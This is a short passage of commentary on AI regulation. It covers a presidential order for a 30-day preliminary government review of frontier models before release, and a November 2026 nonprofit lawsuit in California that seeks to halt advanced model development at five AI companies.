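Existing government rules require much less. Insurance Business reports that President Trump signed an order giving the government 30 days for a preliminary review of the most powerful American models before their release. Such a review might catch a dangerous product, but it wouldn't cover a model that a company uses only internally.

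On 12 November 2026, a week before Anthropic's shares began trading, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. Claims Journal reported that the nonprofits want to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Anthropic had warned investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation" (quoted by Chakravorti).

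A court order could make all five companies stop at the same time, since none of them will stop alone. The order would not bind developers in China, and laws against misleading advertising and unfair competition are an awkward basis for halting a technology. The suit also gives executives a reason to say less about the danger in public. If they did, investors and everyone else would know less about how the people building these systems judge the risk.
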